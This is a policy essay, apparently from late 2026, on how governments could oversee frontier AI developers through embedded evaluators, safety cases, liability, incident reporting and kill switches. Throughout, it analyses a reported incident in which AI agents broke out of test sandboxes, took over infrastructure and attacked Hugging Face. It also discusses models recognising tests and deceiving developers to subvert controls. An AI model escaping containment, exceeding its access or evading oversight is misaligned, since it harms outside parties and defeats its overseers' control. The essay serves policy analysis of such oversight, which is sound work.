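Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to delay their products, or to meet a standard that keeps smaller companies out, may violate American antitrust law even if their purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Developers that want to slow down together may therefore ask Congress for an exemption. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restates his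 plan for governments and industry to control the pace of AI together. This would be legally safer if a government gave the orders.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is suspicious of antitrust exemptions, and the history of stockbroking gives one reason for suspicion. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged customers fixed commissions for well over a century. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the commissions because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. The SEC abolished fixed commissions that year, but the exemption had protected an arrangement that mainly benefited brokers. A similar exemption for AI could let the leading developers keep out a cheaper rival by calling it unsafe.

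Without an antitrust exemption, a developer that wants to slow down may have to do it alone and lose customers to its rivals. Congress could allow companies to exchange information about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards while still banning agreements about prices and customers. An exemption would be less necessary if a regulator could order a delay, because the companies would not have to agree on one. A company also needs no exemption to act on its own, as Anthropic did when it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

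### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access to their offices and systems that employees have. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and question staff directly. They could therefore look for failures during development, when the summer's break-ins occurred.

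Anthropic announced in October that METR, an outside evaluator, had begun work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object publicly to a redaction but cannot reveal the redacted material.

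METR is more independent than most auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including UK AISI. But Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR also depends on companies for access, and that dependence had already influenced how it drafted the Hugging Face report.

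Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. METR has the highest, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has the lowest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterward. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as its negotiations went on, according to a person familiar with them.

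The consulting firm Accenture will also evaluate Anthropic's models, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists financial independence as something a good evaluator needs. The fee could matter a great deal to Faculty, even if it matters little to Accenture as a whole. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a wider interest in public confidence in the technology.

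OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan when METR moved in. That was only a month after OpenAI's pledge, so the delay doesn't prove bad faith, but it shows why one company's public promise is a poor substitute for a rule that applies to all. Amodei himself now wants a law requiring embedded evaluators because, he argues, a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

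Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. In comments published in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell works in security and may have an interest in more auditing, but his concern has some support, since METR had to rely on an AI model to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

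These evaluators can warn Anthropic's managers, and METR can also warn the public, but none of them can stop a release or shut down a training run.

### What happened at Boeing

In June 2026, Amodei cited aircraft regulation as a model for AI and wanted qualified third parties to do the testing, The Decoder reported. In American aviation, however, the manufacturers' own employees do much of the inspecting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of them to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, while the FAA oversees the arrangement and can refuse certification.

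Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A US House committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the simulator result, but the agency did not learn of it.

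The committee also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark treat the case as a failure of public oversight. They say the FAA's supervision was badly underfunded and that government inspectors had repeatedly reported its weaknesses before the crashes.

The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. Doing all of the work in-house would take far more engineers than the agency employs. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on the agency's behalf.

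METR's staff are better placed than Boeing's inspectors were because they do not work for the company they assess and can publish what they find. But Boeing's inspectors had detailed safety rules to apply and an agency that could ground the aircraft. An AI law could combine independent staff with an agency that has similar power.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had privately shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would require regular assessments of the largest developers by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Even with that condition, an evaluator who hopes to keep the contract has a reason to please the developer.

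An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., could suspend the model, at the department's request. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that these conditions leave out harms such as AI-powered fraud.

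The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, so the Illinois and California audit schemes could end soon after they began. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft was early and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

Anthropic's draft bill angered many advocates of AI safety. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. In June, for example, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its models without asking a judge. The legal analyst Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was more favourable. He calls the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than Trahan and Obernolte's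 FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns and on the power to write rules. He prefers Anthropic's provisions on auditors, which would keep them employed continuously and give them better access to information. He also sees a case for limiting shutdown powers if one fears that a president might use them against a company he dislikes.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company would like in law. thezvi reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but without a standard of proof so high that nobody could use the power when needed. He added that the bill would leave export controls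 and other national security powers intact. Final wording that made this clear would answer much of Hashim's objection.

Cimino also pointed to changes that Anthropic had made after the summer's break-ins. Under them, a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release, and developers would have to report any model that broke out of its containment and got into outside systems. thezvi welcomed the first change but argued that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would still not meet the threshold for blocking a model. That depends on how a judge reads the bill, because its test concerns future risk rather than past damage. A model that had broken into one company might pose a billion-dollar risk to the next. But the government would have to prove this, and thezvi noted that its main evidence from inside the developer would probably come from an evaluator the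 developer had picked.

Anthropic promised to revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Cimino said the new text would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators, and that the company was looking for ways to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer searches for a lenient evaluator. Amodei's proposals of 30 November went further. They would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal minimum and would require tests by public agencies or licensed third parties. Those proposals are an outline, while the draft was legislative text, so Anthropic's next draft will be better evidence of whether its position has changed.

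| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Private regulator; government checks outcomes | Private regulator, if its licence says so |
| Newsom panel's licensed auditors | – | Developer | – | – |
| Industry body like FINRA | The body | Member companies | The body and the agency above it | The body, if Congress gives it the power |
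| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR and Anthropic; the public after redactions | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still at an early stage | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer, from a register | Developer | Commerce Department, for imminent risks | A federal judge, if the department asks |

### What an auditor can find

An independent auditor has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result, but its tests have the same limits. If a developer and an auditor each run 10,000 independent tests without seeing a harmful answer, their combined upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the developer alone. Even the lower figure is far too high for a catastrophic harm. The auditor also has no better theory for predicting how a model will answer requests that nobody has tried, and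 the model may distinguish the auditor's tests from ordinary use as easily as it does the developer's.

An auditor can learn more by looking beyond the model's answers. Like a government examiner, an auditor with an employee's access can check sandboxes and alerts and see whether the developer left bad results out of its report. This requires the developer to hand over the right records. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR relied partly on internal documents, written answers and interviews that Anthropic supplied. An evaluator who can search the company's systems is harder to mislead than one who has to ask for each document.

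Outsiders can also contribute to failures, as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its supplier Irregular showed. Evaluators with deep access are also targets for theft. In 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but a similar theft would be more serious now that METR staff can use Anthropic's internal systems.

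Readers may not be able to check an auditor's work either. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions in METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research might prevent readers from checking it. A regulator with a legal right to read unredacted reports could check such work without publishing a company's secrets.

Financial auditors judge a company's accounts against detailed accounting standards. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR has promised to describe the limits of its access in each report, which will help readers judge how far to trust a favourable finding. Until there are common standards, an auditor and a developer can agree to leave the most dangerous part of the developer's work out of the audit, and the report may still say that the auditor found no problems.

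## Proposals that ask less of a regulator's knowledge

A regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe can still require the developer to prove that it is, make the developer pay for any harm, or order the model switched off. Such rules put more of the work or the cost on the company that knows the model best. Some reduce what officials need to know, but others only postpone the difficult judgement or pass it to a court.

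### Making the developer prove safety

In a safety case, the developer argues that its system is safe enough for a stated use, and an assessor looks for flaws in the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. Britain applied it to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Operators had to submit a safety case for every platform and could not operate a platform until the regulator had accepted its case.

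Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case for its hacking tests in July 2026. The main claim might have been that the agents would not reach anyone else's systems. To support it, OpenAI would have had to show that the sandboxes blocked every route to the internet, that agents could not take over the package store, and that staff would quickly stop a run if an agent got out anyway. The evidence could include a map of the network, a report from experts who tried to break into the store, and the results of unannounced drills. If the assessor saw a 10 per cent chance of an escape and a 20 per cent chance that staff would then fail to stop it, the chance of an uncontained escape would be 2 per cent. The authority would have to decide whether that was low enough, and could approve the tests, refuse them or allow fewer agents.

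Both the store and the staff's response failed. The experts might have missed the store's vulnerabilities. A drill would probably have exposed the weak response, and an assessor can run one without understanding language models.

A safety case covers only the dangers that somebody thought to list. OpenAI's leaders did not understand that the agents were communicating, so a safety case would probably have left this out. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that nobody, including the developer, can identify every harm from a language model in advance.

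Assessors can also accept a bad safety case. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the manufacturer had left open about 40 per cent of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case. Officials had accepted it largely because everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe. An authority that relies on safety cases doesn't have to collect the evidence itself, but someone there still has to understand the case.

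### Whether a developer could meet a strict standard

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues set out the main kinds of argument that a safety case for an AI model could use. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. The first argument is the easiest to check, but developers are becoming unable to make it. OpenAI can no longer say that GPT-6 Astra lacks critical hacking ability, and Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which counts against the second argument. The third is weak if the model can tell when it is being tested.

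So probably no developer could now show that a public release of its most capable model would almost never help someone cause a catastrophe. A developer might be able to show this for a narrower release, such as one to fifty vetted customers who use the model without internet access. A strict standard would therefore effectively ban wide release of the most capable models. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

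Developers themselves accept that some rules should be compulsory. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced in September that OpenAI was seeking mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities. If those requirements included a safety case, an authority would first have to establish that the model was capable enough to need one. If the developer tested its own model, it could avoid the requirement by testing badly.

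A 2025 Senate bill would have kept advanced AI systems out of interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department would have run the tests, so the bill would have shifted the burden of proof without reducing the expertise the government needed.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would use outside testers. Kornbluh, who supports the bill, says the government would assign them to check models before release or broad internal use. Assigning testers would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Governor Newsom's panel also suggests that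 the state consider assigning evaluations.

The definition of "broad" internal use matters. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, yet they ran it in more than a thousand agents at once. A definition that counted only employees could miss this kind of use.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, not yet a bill. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced it on 19 November, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. The sponsors promise civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to adopt stricter rules.

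### Making the developer pay

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant who did not take a precaution was careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

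Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that foreseeability works badly for AI. People predict one another fairly well because they share a biology and much of their experience. An AI system can sound human and then fail in ways no human would, so users and bystanders cannot instinctively predict the harm. Developers could learn to predict much of it by testing, but they have the least incentive to look, and what they find may become evidence against them.

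In a hypothetical claim, a developer's agent escapes from a test and destroys a logistics company's records, causing a $20 million loss. Live monitoring would have prevented this for $3 million a year. People in the industry had put the chance of such an escape at 1 per cent a year without studying the problem. A $500,000 study would have shown that the true chance was 20 per cent.

If the court uses the 1 per cent estimate, the expected loss was $200,000 a year. Monitoring cost far more than that, so the developer was not negligent and the logistics company bears the loss. At 20 per cent, the expected loss was $4 million, and the developer should have paid for monitoring. Under strict liability, the developer owes $20 million in either case if the logistics company can prove that the agent caused the damage. The table gives the developer's expected cost in the first year.

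| Rule | Does not study the risk | Studies it and adds monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the court accepts the 1 per cent estimate | Nothing | $3.5 million |
| Negligence, if the court holds that the developer should have known the true chance | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $3.5 million |

In the first row, the developer saves $3.5 million through ignorance, which is Rane's paradox. Negligence law already partly addresses this, as the second row shows. Courts ask what a defendant should have known, and they generally hold manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their own products. The claimant also needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that developers remain responsible for known kinds of failure even if they cannot predict every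 output, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*.

After the summer of 2026, no developer can plausibly call an escape from a test environment unforeseeable. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, so a court may soon consider whether the company could have foreseen an escape earlier. The paradox remains serious for new kinds of failure, where a claimant would have to prove what a study would have found if someone had run it.

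Rane would keep the foreseeability test but change who has to prove what. Regulators would require developers to test their systems and publish the results. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and a developer could rebut this with independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. This is a sensible division of work between regulators and courts, though Kaur's comparison of test prompts with real queries suggests that representative samples are hard to get. In 2025 a jury held Tesla liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, which Rane cites as a rejection of the company's attempt to blame the driver. But the jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver, so shifting blame to the user can still partly succeed.

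Several proposals would make claims easier without imposing strict liability. According to Kornbluh's summary, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable" injuries, so it would keep the test that Rane criticises. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model state bill that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A victim could recover the full loss from any one of the companies responsible. But to decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider its controls, safety protocols and testing before release, much as it would in a negligence case.

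Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senator Kelly's *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points to a gap in military uses, where protections written for conventional weapons makers can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated.

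The EU's revised product liability directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence, or if technical complexity makes a likely defect excessively difficult to prove. A company can usually escape liability by showing that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

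### Harms too large to pay for

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. U.S. agencies value a statistical life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, an attack that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion, almost nine times the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Kornbluh says Anthropic went public. A developer facing such a risk has no financial reason to care about most of the loss, and the victims' families would receive little.

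Compulsory insurance could give insurers, as well as regulators, a reason to inspect AI systems. An insurer that would have to pay for a break-in might demand working sandboxes and charge more without them. But insurers base premiums on past losses, and there have been few so far. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses excluding claims that arise from generative AI.

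Nuclear power shows the limits of insurance. American reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that total and leaves further compensation to Congress, so the public bears any losses above it.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same conduct has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident that reaches court, punitive damages of $10 billion would make the developer face the full expected loss in advance.

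This is logical, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $10 billion award for a $20 million accident would be 500 times the compensation. The court would also need an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which no feasible number of tests can provide.

### Reports before anyone is hurt

An authority needs little knowledge of AI to receive incident reports, but it needs more to define an incident well and to recognise a minor incident as a warning.

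Obernolte and Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has a broader definition than California's current law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the definition has four independent triggers, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model.

OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet around 26 May. If that counted as loss of control, a 15-day deadline would have brought a report by about 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. The 48-hour deadline that Newsom's panel recommends would have brought it almost two weeks earlier. The report would have helped only if OpenAI had recognised the event as reportable and officials had asked the right questions about it. A reporting deadline also can't help while the developer is unaware of the incident,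 as in the first part of Australia's 84-day wait.

Definitions can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress ordered reporting of critical cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later nobody had agreed on what counts as one. Listing specific events in the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does, could avoid some of that delay, though companies would still dispute what "loss of control" means.

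### An off switch

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

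An inspector can test a shutdown switch without understanding the model, by naming a model without warning and timing how long the developer takes to stop every copy. The developer has to know where all the copies are, which can be hard. In July, OpenAI needed four extra days to find one little-used version of its research model. The model must also be unable to interfere with the switch. Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's plan would require switches that the companies' own AIs cannot compromise. This is a reasonable condition, given that agents took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A switch cannot stop copies of a published model on other people's computers.

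Deciding when to use the switch takes much more knowledge. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would use it, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on could cause harm. An official would have to weigh that harm against a danger that may be visible only in the developer's records. Slowing the system or cutting off its internet access would sometimes be safer.

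The government already makes such decisions without clear rules. In a LawAI commentary, Bullock describes the June suspension of Anthropic's models as a scramble in which surprised officials used powers not designed for frontier AI. A statute could at least specify what evidence officials need and how a company can appeal.

The bill's coverage has gaps. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system if its training cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If officials counted revenue separately for each model, a new model would escape the rules when people knew least about it. Developers would have 15 days to report incidents, but would not have to report those that occurred during "red-teaming or other structured testing." The bill also covers only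 systems that a company offers to others. The attack that prompted the bill began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, more than a third of the daily revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year.

### When the agency is late

Kornbluh's default rules for missed deadlines can help or harm safety, depending on the default. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises a proposed federal framework in which CAISSI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it did not finish in time. If developers submitted 20 models a year and CAISSI could evaluate 12, eight would reach the public without a completed evaluation. If the default were to delay release instead, those eight would wait, and developers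 would have a reason to lobby for a larger CAISSI budget or for the repeal of the rule.

American drug law uses both defaults. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it sends the FDA its plan, unless the agency objects, but it may not sell the drug without approval. An AI law could similarly delay a general release when an evaluation is late but let a small trial with vetted customers go ahead.

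Some rules don't require regulators to evaluate models. According to Common Dreams, Amodei's November outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build more advanced ones. Once the law defined what counts as a new model, an inspector with access to the developer's records could enforce this by checking dates.

The midterm elections have improved these bills' future chances more than their current position. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

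| Proposal | Main duty on developers | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Checks by government-assigned testers; liability for foreseeable injuries | Outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Working off switch; reports within 15 days | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports, some without harm | Introduced in July; Trahan has summarised a revision that would keep stricter state laws, but its text has not appeared |
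| California panel's plan | Proof that shutdown works; reports within 48 hours | Recommendations; legislature returns on 7 December |

### Regulating uses instead of models

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a strong case against concentrating on models. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is selling shoes or committing fraud. The email provider and the bank have more context, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restricting powerful models to a few organisations is hard to enforce and leaves society vulnerable if one of them fails. They propose strengthening defences and gathering better evidence on how AI is used and how it fails.

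Under this approach, regulators need to know much less about AI. A medicines agency can check whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours without a theory of language models. The approach also avoids Hanson's objection that controls on models must keep expanding as computing gets cheaper. The Hugging Face attack also gives it some support, because the company's own staff cut off the intruders a week before OpenAI recognised them as its agents.

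But by then the agents had administrator-level access and four private code repositories. Nobody was using the agents for a purpose that a sector regulator oversees, so rules on use would not have applied. Some defences also take much longer to develop than others. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, while the first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast.

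Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more general objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears that companies would only meet the government's standard, leaving "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. This can happen when a rule specifies equipment or tests, but it is less likely under strict liability, because a developer that does only the minimum still pays for the harm. Thierer also describes the Hugging Face attack as a system doing what someone had directed it to do. He said this in July, before METR found that the agents had recognised the attack as outside their task.

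Relying on better defences also leaves potential victims to pay much of the cost. Hugging Face had done nothing to invite the attack, but it had to investigate and repair its systems. Congress could adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities and still make developers pay for part of the defences, through liability or a levy.
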